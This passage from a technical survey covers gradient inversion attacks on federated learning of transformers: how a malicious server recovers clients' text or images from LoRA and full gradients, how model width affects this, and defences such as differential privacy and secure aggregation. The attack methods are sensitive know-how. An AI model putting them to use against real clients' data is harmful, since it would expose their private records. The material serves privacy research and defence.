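where x_i is the vector for token i, including its position vector, and u_i and v_i are that token's values in the two coordinates reserved for column k's position. Their product is about −10,000 for the token in that position and close to zero for the others. The column is therefore almost exactly a multiple of one token vector. The server divides by the known multiplier, subtracts the position vector and looks up the word. If the client's example happens to belong to the class that the model predicts, the gradient is zero, so the server picks another class and tries again in the next round.

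A LoRA matrix of rank r can reveal only r tokens this way, but the server can recover more by assigning different positions to different blocks. At rank 4, four blocks are enough for 16 tokens. Several blocks at rank 2 gave the same scores as one block at rank 16.

Sami and colleagues tested MineGrad on 16-token texts from five datasets. It had a ROUGE-L of 100 on BERT-base and on both sizes of RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, and 91 to 94 on BERT-large. On GPT-2 it recovered more than 99% of tokens. Recovery was lower on longer texts, falling from 100% of tokens in 16-token texts to 79% in 32-token texts in one test on RoBERTa-base. Replacing the embedding table as well improved recovery on long texts.

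For batches, the server replaces the embedding table with random vectors. Each gradient column then gives the average of the embeddings at one position across all M texts. The server compares this average with every vocabulary embedding and keeps the M closest matches. Each token's contribution to the average shrinks as 1/M, but chance similarity with absent tokens shrinks only as 1/√M, so in large enough batches the server can no longer reliably distinguish present tokens from absent ones.

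| Texts in the batch | Tokens recovered, RoBERTa-base, rank 4 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 97.8–99.8% |
| 16 | 85.8–91.1% |
| 32 | 60.2–66.3% |
| 64 | 41.6–52.2% |

These figures count the tokens recovered at each position. The matching step doesn't link the tokens into texts, so recovering 99% of them doesn't mean recovering 99% of the sentences. The server still recovers most of the names and numbers in a small batch.

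MineGrad also works on vision transformers, because the gradient contains the patch vector and the server doesn't need a vocabulary to decode it. At rank 4, the recovered pictures were close to the originals, with LPIPS scores of 0.20 on CIFAR-10 and 0.21 on CIFAR-100, averaged over 100 small images. The attack didn't need a generator or similar images.

MineGrad's main weakness is that its altered model predicts the same class for every input, so a client that tested the model before training would notice at once. Sami and colleagues reply that phones often train in the background while nobody is watching, and that a single round can be enough. Secure aggregation doesn't help much, because the server can send zeros for both LoRA matrices to everyone except its target, which makes the other clients' gradients zero. The attack still recovered 16-token texts completely from gradients summed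 over as many as 100 clients. Clipping the gradients to 1, however, stopped the attack.

### How far does low rank help?

Low rank helps most against exact recovery by a server that only observes. When a client trains a rank-8 LoRA on paragraphs of text, the gradients span far too few directions for DAGER's check to work, whereas the full gradient of the same model could expose thousands of tokens.

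But r limits only what one matrix reveals in one update, and the server usually gets more than that. In the first attention layer, the query and value matrices receive the same token vectors, so if both have LoRA matrices, their gradients together can reveal up to 2r directions. The server could also in principle combine gradients from many rounds. Because the embedding table is frozen, a sentence enters the first layer as the same vectors each time the client trains on it, so the combined gradients could eventually cover the tokens' whole span. That would move the limit back from r towards d. DAGER checks one gradient per layer and doesn't try this. It may be difficult in practice, because B changes slowly and each new round might add only faint directions, which rounding could hide.

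The rank of the LoRA matrices also doesn't limit what the gradients of other trained weights reveal. An adapter after the embedding layer or a set of position embeddings can reveal what the LoRA matrices conceal, even if it is tiny compared with the model. A client that relies on low rank therefore has to check which parts of the model are trainable and where the frozen weights came from. In federated learning, the server usually chooses the trainable parts and supplies the frozen weights.

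## Are larger models easier or harder to attack?

Wider language models are easier to attack with a span check, because the hidden dimension limits how much text the check can recover. This is well supported for decoders when clients send full gradients. Attacks that gradually refine a guess at the input show no consistent trend with model size. GradViT recovered more from larger vision transformers, but Valadi and colleagues, who used gradient matching without a learned prior, got only noise from one of the same models.

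### What "larger" can mean

A model can grow in several ways, and each affects different attacks.

A model's width (its hidden dimension d) limits how many tokens a span check can handle. Depth hardly affects DAGER, which uses only the first two attention layers, but gradient matching has to compute gradients through every layer. More parameters give gradient matching more gradient values to match, but don't by themselves help a span check. A larger vocabulary gives attacks on text more candidates to test. In a vision transformer, smaller patches give an attacker more pieces to put in the right place.

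Parameter count and width usually grow together, but parameter count grows much faster. Llama 3.1 70B has about 500 times as many weights as the smallest GPT-2 but is only 11 times as wide. The number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of the width, and larger models also have more layers. The amount of text a span check can recover therefore grows much more slowly than parameter count.

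### Why width helps a span check

The gradient from n tokens normally spans n dimensions, however wide the model is. In a wider model, those n dimensions are a smaller share of the whole space, so a wrong candidate is more likely to stand out. For a random vector of length one, the expected squared distance from the span is

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = 1 - \frac{n}{d}$$

With 600 tokens, this is 0.22 in GPT-2 (d = 768) and 0.85 in Llama 2 7B (d = 4,096). When n equals d, it reaches zero and every candidate passes. Real embeddings should follow the same trend, although they aren't random.

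The experiments in *DAGER* fit this well. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores.

| Text and batch size | GPT-2 (d = 768) | GPT-2 Large (d = 1,280) | Llama 2 7B (d = 4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, 128 | 30.3 | not tested | 99.5 |
| SST-2, 128 | 13.7 | not tested | 98.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, 32 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, 64 | 2.8 | 44.1 | 97.9 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, 128 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 |

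Besides differing in width, GPT-2 and Llama 2 split text into tokens differently. Llama 2 has a smaller vocabulary, which leaves fewer wrong candidates, but DAGER's first check doesn't reveal token positions in Llama 2, which should make that model harder to attack.

The two GPT-2 models make a cleaner comparison because they share a vocabulary and a method of encoding positions. GPT-2 Large has three times as many layers, but DAGER doesn't use the extra ones. With 64 film-review sentences, DAGER scores 44.1 on GPT-2 Large and 2.8 on the smaller model, which is therefore good evidence that width itself matters. The score of zero at batch size 128 is also consistent with this, since twice as many sentences would far exceed 1,280 tokens.

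Vocabulary size seems to matter little. Llama 3.1 8B is as wide as Llama 2 7B and has four times the vocabulary (128,256 tokens against 32,000), but DAGER still scored above 99 on batches of 32.

A wider model helps the attacker only if the span limits the attack. On BERT, DAGER already failed on batches of eight film-review sentences, far below the token limit set by the model's width, because it had too many combinations of words to test. A wider encoder would have just as many combinations. With LoRA, the rank r sets the token limit instead, so a rank-8 LoRA matrix on a 70-billion-parameter model reveals no more directions than a rank-8 matrix on GPT-2.

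### How much text fits below the limit

A span check works only if there are fewer than d tokens in total, so on GPT-2 it can handle up to 38 texts of 20 tokens each. The table repeats this calculation for the models and widths listed in *DAGER*.

| Model | Weights | d | 20-token texts | 500-token texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 768 | 38 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 137 million | 768 | 38 | 1 |
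| GPT-2 Large | 812 million | 1,280 | 63 | 2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.7 billion | 4,096 | 204 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 billion | 4,096 | 204 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.6 billion | 8,192 | 409 | 16 |

These are upper limits for the basic check, and recovery can weaken slightly before the limit. For BERT, they apply only to finding which tokens were present. Each limit covers all the text in a client's update, so for a FedAvg client it includes everything the client trains on in that round.

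*DAGER* predicts that the privacy risk will grow as models get wider. That holds if clients keep sending the same amount of text per update, but larger models are often used with longer documents. If a client moves from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 70B, and from 500-token texts to 8,000-token ones, still only one text fits below the limit.

### What the attack costs on a larger model

*DAGER* also derives how the attack's running time grows. For a decoder such as Llama, which adds positions inside attention, the time is of the order of

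$$T B V d^2 + d^3 + T^4 B^3 d^2$$

T is the length of the longest text, B is the batch size and V is the vocabulary size. The first term is the computation needed to test the vocabulary, the second to find the span, and the third to assemble the sentences. Doubling the width quadruples the first and third terms and multiplies the second by eight. Depth doesn't appear, because the attack runs candidates only through the first block.

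Going from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B multiplies d² by 28, but the measured attack time only roughly quadrupled, from about 6 minutes to 24 minutes per batch of 32 film-review sentences. The Llama 2 tests ran on a faster GPU, so these times understate the extra computation.

With 128 sentences per batch, the attack on Llama 2 took 1.6 hours for CoLA, 2.6 for SST-2 and 5.2 for Rotten Tomatoes. The paper summarizes this as "> 2 hours per batch", which is slightly too high for CoLA, which has the shortest texts, and well below the time for Rotten Tomatoes, which has the longest. The attack on GPT-2 was much faster at that batch size, but only because it usually found nothing and stopped.

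Five hours on one GPU is not much for an attacker who wants one hospital's records. Attacking a thousand such batches would take that GPU about seven months, so the compute time does limit mass surveillance.

The running time of FedSpy-LLM, the gradual search by Meerza and colleagues, also grew much more slowly than model size. On clinical notes in batches of four, it took 9 hours on GPT-2 and 14 hours on Llama 2 7B, which has about 50 times as many weights. It took 39 hours on BERT, which is slightly smaller than GPT-2. BERT ran on one GPU and the others ran on two, but that alone wouldn't explain a fourfold difference. The type of model seems to have affected running time more than its size did.

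### Gradual searches give mixed results

Meerza and colleagues tested FedSpy-LLM on four Llama models with CoLA sentences. The table gives ROUGE-1.

| Batch size | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 93.6 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 98.2 |
| 32 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 66.7 | 87.2 |
| 64 | 51.7 | 55.2 | 52.3 | 69.1 |

The paper calls the differences between model sizes "minimal". That is reasonable for the two Llama 2 models, which are 3.5 points apart at batch size 64, but not for Llama 3.1, where the larger model scored 16.8 points higher at batch size 64 and 20.5 points higher at 32. The ROUGE-2 gap at batch size 32 was even wider, with 49.3 for the smaller model and 84.1 for the larger. The table has no error ranges, but standard deviations in the paper's main comparison of attacks were mostly between one and two points.

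The scores follow width quite closely. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are equally wide and scored almost the same. Llama 2 13B is a quarter wider than the 7B model and scored slightly higher. Llama 3.1 70B is twice as wide as the 8B model, and its gain over that model was much larger.

The hidden-dimension limit can't explain the improvement, however. DAGER recovered batches of 64 CoLA sentences perfectly from GPT-2, so those batches fit within 768 dimensions and were nowhere near the limit of any Llama model. The improvement may instead come from FedSpy-LLM's penalty on guesses that leave the span. The same text fills a smaller share of a wider space, so the penalty rules out more wrong answers. FedSpy-LLM similarly suggests that the "more substantial" gradients of larger models make this penalty more effective.

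DAGER also scored 99.9 on Llama 2 7B, using the same dataset and batch size with which FedSpy-LLM scored 51.7. The gradient therefore contained nearly all the information, but FedSpy-LLM's gradual search failed to extract much of it.

In an appendix to the same paper, the trend is reversed for GPT-2. At batch size 64, ROUGE-1 fell from 86.3 on the small model to 77.9 on the medium one and 58.7 on the large one. Meerza and colleagues write that reconstruction is harder on larger models because gradient information is spread more widely. They don't reconcile this with their explanation for Llama.

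The GPT-2 trend may be partly due to a mistake. The small model's scores at batch sizes 32 and 64 are identical to DAGER's in another table of the paper. In that table, FedSpy-LLM scored 47.7 on GPT-2 at batch size 64. If 47.7 replaced 86.3, the medium model would leak the most and there would be no steady trend.

The paper's comparison of attacks at batch size 4 is also a reason for caution. The ROUGE-1 scores of TAG, LAMP, APRIL and FILM on GPT-2 are all 90% of their scores on BERT, to the last reported decimal, both with and without adapters. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce such a constant ratio, and the paper doesn't explain it. Other researchers need to reproduce its results on model size before anyone relies on them.

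Li and Li provide another check, because they ran several attacks on both GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B, which is as wide as Llama 2 7B. On batches of eight film reviews, size made almost no difference:

- DAGER had a ROUGE-1 of 68.2 on GPT-2 and 69.3 on GPT-J.
- SOMP had a ROUGE-1 of 87.4 on GPT-2 and 88.4 on GPT-J.

This is hard to reconcile with the argument about width. If the reviews exceeded GPT-2's limit, DAGER should have done much better on a model more than five times as wide, and if they didn't, it should have scored close to 100 on both. Something else probably held the attack back, perhaps a cap on the search or a difference in how Li and Li rebuilt it. GRAB, which relies on gradient matching, did worse on the larger model with eight CoLA sentences (53.5 against 73.6) but slightly better with eight film reviews (19.7 against 16.9).

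Llama 3.1 70B is the largest model in any of these experiments, but none of them tested the limit on how much text can be recovered from its gradients at once. *DAGER* reports a ROUGE-1 of 99.9 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but for one film-review sentence at a time, which uses well under 1% of the 8,192 dimensions. FedSpy-LLM's largest batches would have been within even GPT-2's limit. The figures of 409 short texts and 16 long ones are therefore predictions from algebra that has held up at a width of 4,096.

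### Images: more leakage, but a harder search

Hatamizadeh and colleagues ran GradViT on vision transformers of three sizes and two patch sizes, using ImageNet photographs in batches of eight. A lower LPIPS means the recovered image is closer to the original.

| Model | Width | Patch size in pixels | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T/16 | 192 | 16 | 12.5 | 0.483 |
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 16 | 13.7 | 0.412 |
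| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 16 | 15.5 | 0.295 |
| ViT-S/32 | 384 | 32 | 12.4 | 0.505 |
| ViT-B/32 | 768 | 32 | 13.6 | 0.436 |

They conclude that models with more parameters and smaller patches reveal more. All these models have 12 layers, so the comparison tests width as much as parameter count.

The hidden-dimension limit doesn't explain these results either. Eight images split into 16-pixel patches produce 1,576 token vectors, more than the width of any model in the table. With 32-pixel patches they produce only 400, within the width of ViT-B, yet GradViT recovered less.

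Compression in the first layer is a possible explanation. A 16-pixel patch has 768 colour values. ViT-B/16 maps them to 768 numbers, which loses nothing if the map is invertible, while ViT-S/16 compresses them to 384 and ViT-T/16 to 192. A 32-pixel patch has 3,072 values, so ViT-B/32 compresses them fourfold and ViT-S/32 eightfold. LPIPS gets worse as compression increases, from 0.295 with no compression to 0.412 at twofold, 0.436 and 0.483 at fourfold, and 0.505 at eightfold. Five models are too few to confirm this explanation, and the compression isn't a strict barrier, because the gradient of the first layer's weights is built from the uncompressed patches. An image divided into smaller patches also has more patch borders for GradViT's patch-edge loss to use.

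Training also affects leakage, and a small model can leak more than a larger one because of how it was trained. DeiT models come in the same three sizes as the ViT models but use a different training recipe. Without distillation (training a model to imitate another one), DeiT reconstructions improved from an LPIPS of 0.489 for the smallest model to 0.413 for the largest. That difference of 0.076 is smaller than the 0.118 between DeiT-B/16 and ViT-B/16, which are the same size. Distillation increased leakage at every size, and the smallest DeiT with distillation leaked slightly more by both measures than the next size up without it.

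Valadi and colleagues' results, by contrast, suggest that larger models are harder to attack. Without a learned prior, attacks on ViT-B/16, the largest of their five models, recovered only noise, while attacks on the much smaller Swin-T recovered some of the image's structure.

Both findings can be true, because a larger model's gradient can contain more information about an image and still make the image harder to find. GradViT's prior and patch-edge loss guide the search, and without them its reconstructions from ViT-B/16 showed only some features of the photographs and lacked detail. So size may mainly help attackers who have enough outside knowledge to use the extra information. But Valadi and colleagues' models differ in design as well as size, so their results don't isolate the effect of size. The missing experiment is to attack ViT-T, ViT-S and ViT-B with and without the same prior.

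Depth alone seems to make little difference to plain gradient matching on small images. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Swin-S scored less than two decibels higher than Swin-T, which has the same width but half as many blocks. ResNet-101 scored almost the same as ResNet-50.

### A bound that doesn't depend on the attack

All these results depend on how good a particular attack is. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, instead derived a ceiling on what any attack could learn when the server sees only the sum of clients' updates. They measured leakage as mutual information, which is how much the sum reduces uncertainty about one client's update. For one round of FedSGD with N clients and batches of B examples, one version of the bound is

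$$I \le \frac{Ck}{(N-1)B} + \frac{k}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1}$$

C is a constant that depends on how the gradients are distributed. The important quantity is k, the number of independent directions in which gradients vary from one example to another. (This is the rank of the gradient's covariance matrix, a different quantity from the rank of a single gradient matrix in the span check.)

The number of weights affects the bound only through k. If the gradients of extra weights only repeat existing directions, the bound doesn't change. Elkordy and colleagues conclude that leakage doesn't have to grow in proportion to model size.

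This is only weak reassurance for large language models, whose k may be very large. If k is a million and 20 clients take part, the second term alone allows about 37,000 bits. A 20-token sentence from GPT-2's vocabulary contains at most 312 bits, so the theorem couldn't rule out an attack that recovers more than a hundred such sentences, though such an attack may not be possible.

The proof also assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, which isn't true of hospitals with different patients. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the estimated leakage fell below 5% of the information in a batch once 20 clients took part. To apply the bound to a large transformer, someone would first have to estimate how k grows with model size.

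## Which protections stop recovery, and what do they cost?

Differential privacy is the only protection covered here whose guarantee extends to future attacks, but the noise it requires can badly reduce accuracy. Smaller amounts of noise stop some attacks and only weaken others. Secure aggregation hides each client's update with almost no loss of accuracy, but the server can still attack the sum, and a malicious server can alter the model to make private data easier to recover from it. Pruning can fail against attackers who account for it. Token shuffling worked well against some attacks, but its developers didn't test it against attackers who know about it.

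### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect what a client sends. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CENSOR*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

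A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure, such as one in 100,000.

Suppose an attacker knows everything in a client's batch except one date, which is equally likely to be any of 365 days. If we ignore δ, an ε of 1 limits the attacker's chance of naming the right date to 0.7%, up from 0.3% for a blind guess. An ε of 8 raises that limit to 89%. It would still protect a random ten-token sequence, because the chance of guessing the sequence is so small that it stays tiny even when multiplied by about 3,000, the most that an ε of 8 allows. So a weak guarantee can prevent the recovery of whole sentences and still expose a detail with few possible values.

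The usual procedure clips each example's gradient and then adds noise to the average:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{b}{\|g_i\|_2}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here g_i is the gradient of example i, and b is the clipping bound. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than b to length b and keeps its direction. With b = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). The last term adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every entry.

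After clipping, replacing one example can move the average by at most 2b/B, so the noise only has to hide a change of that size. A standard formula gives a sufficient amount for one update:

$$\sigma = \frac{2b}{B} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

For b = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 1.2 with eight examples and about 0.0012 with 8,000. The guarantee weakens as a client sends more updates, so longer training needs more noise per update.

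This version protects each example separately, so a patient mentioned in fifty of a hospital's records gets much weaker protection than any one record does. Clipping the client's whole update and adding noise to it protects all the client's data together, but the noise then has to hide a much larger change.

### Clipping without noise

Clipping alone doesn't hide the data. It multiplies each example's gradient by a positive number, which rescales the rows of the error matrix E in the attention gradient XᵀE but leaves the token vectors in X and their span unchanged.

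In experiments, clipping has mostly failed to prevent recovery. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 100 of 128 film-review sentences from Pythia-160M both with and without it. In *CENSOR*, Zhang and colleagues explain that an attacker trying to recover images can estimate the clipping bound from the lengths of the gradients it receives and use that estimate to guide the reconstruction. Clipping did stop MineGrad, the malicious-server attack on LoRA.

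### Noise without a guarantee

Shrikanth and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the shared gradient, and recovery fell from 100 sentences to none at every noise level they tried. They don't report ε or how the noise affected the model's accuracy.

This result probably reflects how their attack works more than how well noise protects text. The attack accepts a sentence only if several parts of the gradient agree closely, and noise disturbs that agreement. Noise also gives every row of the embedding gradient non-zero values, which hides the exact word list. An attacker who expected noise could look for unusually large rows instead and accept looser matches, but the researchers report no test of this.

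TIGER shows how much a different attack can recover from noisy gradients. Kalikman and colleagues tested the attack on Gemma-3-4B with 16-token passages. The table gives the ROUGE-1 scores.

| Noise σ | 1 passage | 2 passages | 4 passages | 8 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 97.4 | 89.8 | 92.9 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 94.1 | 49.6 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 71.1 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

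DAGER scored between 85.8 and 93.7 without noise, but zero at every noise level. Part of that failure may be due to its first-layer threshold, which stayed at 10⁻⁵ even when the noise was much larger.

TIGER can tolerate noise because the noise spreads over all directions in a gradient matrix, while the text affects only a few. In a d × d matrix, noise alone produces directions with a strength of up to about 2σ√d. An attacker can keep the directions that are clearly stronger than this and discard the rest. Averaging over more passages weakens each passage's contribution, which helps explain why the same noise protects a batch of eight much better than a single passage.

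The encoder, EmbeddingGemma-300M, was more sensitive to noise. Noise of 0.00001 cut ROUGE-1 from 90.8 to 48.1 for one passage and from 60.3 to 22.3 for sixteen. The older LAMP attack scored 22.9 on the same sixteen passages with noise and 23.3 without it. A score near 20 may therefore come largely from common words that an attacker would get right without learning much from the gradient.

Kalikman and colleagues describe these as the first successful reconstructions in settings defended by differential privacy. That is misleading, because they added noise without clipping, and without a limit on each example's influence there is no ε to report. Even if every gradient had a length of at most 1, a batch of eight would need roughly a thousand times their largest noise to reach an ε of 1. TIGER shows that adding only a small amount of noise is unsafe, but it doesn't break a meaningful differential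 privacy guarantee.

### What noise costs in accuracy

Kalikman and colleagues measured accuracy by fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B on FictionalQA, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. Accuracy hardly changed until σ exceeded 0.01, then fell towards random guessing by σ = 1. They ran TIGER only up to σ = 0.001, so a client could apparently add ten times more noise than the attack was tested against without losing much accuracy, but nobody knows yet how much TIGER would recover at that level.

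At the upper end of this range, a client with eight examples and a clipping bound of 1 needs a σ of about 1.2 for an ε of 1, and the fine-tuned model was close to guessing at that noise level. The comparison is rough because the accuracy test didn't use clipping, but it shows why it is difficult for a client with little data to get a strong privacy guarantee without losing accuracy.

BERT tolerated noise less well in the earlier tests by Balunović and colleagues. They fine-tuned it to judge whether CoLA sentences are grammatical and measured the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random ones. They then attacked single sentences with two versions of LAMP, one that uses TAG's measure of the distance between gradients and one that compares only the gradients' directions.

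| Noise σ | Matthews correlation | ROUGE-1, TAG's distance | ROUGE-1, direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.557 | 87.5 | 89.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.551 | 79.2 | 81.2 |
| 0.005 | 0.464 | 73.5 | 43.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.364 | 69.6 | 27.7 |

The largest noise cut the model's score by about a third, yet one version of the attack still recovered most of the words. Someone who tested only the other version would have thought the noise worked well. Because gradient sizes differ between models, the same σ can have very different effects, and a value that is safe for BERT may not be safe for Gemma.

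These experiments don't show how much accuracy a language model loses under differential privacy, since none of them measures accuracy at a stated ε. *Decepticons* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier theoretical and practical work in which noise added on clients' devices noticeably reduced accuracy. It also cites evidence that this loss is greatest for underrepresented groups, so a small average loss could hide a large one for some users.

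Who adds the noise affects both whom it protects against and how much noise the combined update contains. If the server adds it after combining the updates, the noise protects clients from each other and from people who use the finished model, but the server has already seen the exact updates. If each client adds noise before sending anything, the guarantee also holds against the server, even if it has altered the model. But the clients' noise accumulates, so with 100 clients the sum contains ten times as much noise as it would if a trusted server had added the same amount once. Clients must also compute a separate gradient for each example before clipping, which takes more memory or time than computing only the average.

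### Secure aggregation: what the server still sees

Secure aggregation hides each client's update without changing the total. In a common design, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so it cancels when the server adds up the updates. For example, suppose Anna and Ben share the number 20, Anna and Carl share 3, and Ben and Carl share 8. If Anna adds 23 to her update, Ben subtracts 12 from his, and Carl subtracts 11 from his, the changes sum to zero.

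| Client | True update | Secret numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | +20, +3 | 28 |
| Ben | 7 | −20, +8 | −5 |
| Carl | 9 | −3, −8 | −2 |
| Total | 21 | 0 | 21 |

Real systems mask every weight this way. They use whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed maximum, so each masked update looks completely random. They also need a way to remove leftover secret numbers when a phone disconnects partway through a round.

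Accuracy barely drops, because only the rounding to whole numbers affects the result. The main drawback is the added communication and computation. If every pair of clients shares a secret, 100 clients need 4,950 secrets. Fowl and colleagues argue that because of this overhead, operators need to know how much aggregation is enough.

For a gradient inversion attack, the sum is equivalent to the gradient of one large batch. Twenty clients contributing 400 tokens each produce 8,000 tokens, which is below the 8,192 dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B. A span check could in principle recover that text if each client computed a single gradient, although the server wouldn't know who wrote which passage unless the text identified its author. For GPT-2, 8,000 tokens would be more than ten times the limit.

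Even exceeding the limit doesn't always prevent recovery. Shrikanth and colleagues' attack worked on the sum of four clients' gradients, which is essentially what secure aggregation gives the server. With eight texts of eight tokens from each client, the attack recovered 90.6% to 100% of the texts from two Pythia models in 34 to 69 seconds. The attacker was another client. Secure aggregation offers no protection against other clients, because every client can see how the shared model changed.

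The protection also depends on how many clients are honest. If the server secretly controls nine of ten participants, it can subtract their updates from the sum and get the tenth client's exact update.

Secure aggregation and differential privacy work well together. Each of 100 clients can add noise with a tenth of the standard deviation that the sum needs, and the total noise is then the same as if a trusted server had added it. This avoids most of the extra accuracy loss from adding noise on clients' devices, but only if the server never sees a sum over fewer clients. If the server isolates one client's update, that update has only a tenth of the intended noise.

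### How a malicious server gets around aggregation

Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the clients' updates to the server, but it doesn't check the model clients used to compute them. A malicious server can exploit this in two ways.

The server can send different models to different clients. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack by Pasquini and colleagues that uses this to learn one target's update despite secure aggregation. In principle, the server gives every other client a model that produces zero gradients, so the sum contains only the target's update. MineGrad does the same with LoRA matrices.

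The server can also send every client the same altered model, with weights that keep different tokens' contributions apart in the gradient. Summing the clients' updates then mixes those contributions much less than usual. Decepticons, an attack by Fowl and colleagues, does this to transformers by changing only the weights and keeping the architecture standard.

The attack combines several kinds of information:

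- **Which words occur.** The server gets a word list from the gradient of the embedding table, as it could with an unaltered model.
- **The token vectors.** The altered MLP layers sort vectors into many narrow ranges according to a single score. If only one vector falls into a range, the server can extract it exactly. Robbing the Fed sorted images by brightness in a similar way.
- **Which sequence each vector belongs to.** The altered attention layer copies part of a sequence's first token into all its other token vectors, so vectors from the same sequence carry the same tag.
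- **Where each token goes.** The server compares the vectors with the model's position vectors and then with the word list.

The word list includes how often each word occurs. Fowl and colleagues estimated these counts with more than 99% accuracy for models whose output layer has a bias, and with 93.1% accuracy for GPT-2, even though it shares one table between input and output. Most of the words in Shrikanth and colleagues' list for GPT-2 were wrong, probably because they kept a fixed 4,096 candidates, while Fowl and colleagues set a cutoff based on the distribution of gradient sizes.

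In tests on Wikipedia text, each article represented a separate user, who contributed a single gradient. On GPT-2, the full attack recovered more than 90% of tokens in their exact positions from single sequences of over 1,000 tokens. When more than 100 users each contributed a 32-token sequence, the attack recovered almost all of the 3,200-plus tokens from the summed gradient and placed more than half of them correctly. TAG, which doesn't alter the model, placed fewer than 20% of tokens correctly even in moderately long single sequences.

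Placing half the tokens correctly would leave many sentences garbled. Accuracy also falls as the amount of text grows, because more vectors land in the same range. But the errors are uneven, so the server can still recover some sequences very well from a gradient summed over a lot of text. Fowl and colleagues doubt that several local training steps would add much protection, because the server usually sets the learning rate. If it chooses a very low one, the weights barely move during those steps, and the total change looks like a single gradient.

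### Can clients detect an altered model?

Clients can easily catch some alterations by comparing fingerprints of the models they received, which shows whether the server sent different versions. This wouldn't expose the Decepticons attack, in which the server can send every client the same weights.

Looking for suspicious weights is harder. Decepticons repeats one pattern throughout the MLP layers and uses some unusually large values, so a client could search for duplicate rows or extreme weights. Fowl and colleagues argue that an attacker could avoid these checks by adding a little noise to the repeated pattern or using less extreme weights, but they don't test the checks or the workarounds. Still, they argue convincingly that a client searching for known patterns will always be behind an attacker who can invent new ones.

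Boenisch and colleagues point out that earlier attacks left obvious signs, such as many identical rows or large blocks of zeros. Their own attack mostly rescales existing weights, which they say is much less noticeable. It perfectly reconstructed more than half the images in batches of 100 ImageNet photographs, and more than 65% of the texts in batches of 100 film reviews. However, they designed it for fully connected and convolutional networks, so these results aren't direct evidence that equally subtle changes work on transformers.

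Clients could also check whether the model still predicts words well. Decepticons changes attention so heavily that the model would probably predict badly, and a client fine-tuning a good pretrained model might notice the sudden drop. This check is useless at the start of training from scratch, when every model predicts badly. The server can also send an altered model for one round and then return to the normal one, so the client can inspect the altered weights later only if it saved them.

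### Pruning and withheld layers

In pruning, also called gradient compression, a client sends only the largest entries of its gradient and replaces the rest with zeros. This reduces communication, so clients may use it even when privacy isn't their goal.

Keeping only the largest gradient entries can disrupt a basic span check. In the earlier two-token example, the gradient columns were (1, 3, 5) and (2, −1, 3). Keeping the three largest entries leaves (0, 3, 5) and (0, 0, 3). The real embedding (1, 0, 2) is then at distance 1 from the span, the same distance as the wrong candidate (1, 1, 0).

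But the entries left after pruning are still exact. An attacker can see which ones the client kept, prune the gradients of its own guesses in the same way, and compare the two. Zhang and colleagues report in *CENSOR* that image attacks have defeated pruning by estimating the share of entries the client removed. Balunović and colleagues found LAMP useful against text gradients with some entries masked. Pruning also hides the word list poorly, because in a model with a separate input table, each surviving input row still reveals a word. Kalikman and colleagues leave pruning and masking for future work, so it's unclear how well a gradual span attack would work against them.

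Withholding whole layers is more predictable, because an attack can't use gradients it doesn't receive. The published version of DAGER can't run without the query gradients of the first two layers, and Shrikanth and colleagues' attack recovered nothing without the output layer's gradient. But other gradients often contain the same information. The key and value gradients in a layer have the same span as the query gradient, under the same conditions, so withholding only one of the three achieves little. TIGER works without the embedding table's gradient and combines evidence from 15 layers, so it might still work if a few of those layers were withheld.

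The drawback is that the server can't train a layer without its gradient. A client that withholds the gradients of enough layers ends up with something close to adapter training, which gives only partial protection.

Zhang and colleagues propose CENSOR, a defence in which a client samples several random updates perpendicular to its true gradient and sends the one that reduces the loss most instead of the gradient. They report better protection than earlier defences on three datasets, in tests on single images. The client has to evaluate several updates in each round, and the results don't show how well the method would protect text.

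### Shuffling tokens and hiding their positions

APRIL's closed-form attack needs the gradient of the position embeddings, so the simplest protection against it is to freeze them. Ye and colleagues developed a more elaborate method, the masked jigsaw puzzle, in which the client shuffles some of the tokens during training and gives those tokens the same "unknown" position vector. For text, it shuffles only within windows of 32 tokens, which keeps the overall order of the passage.

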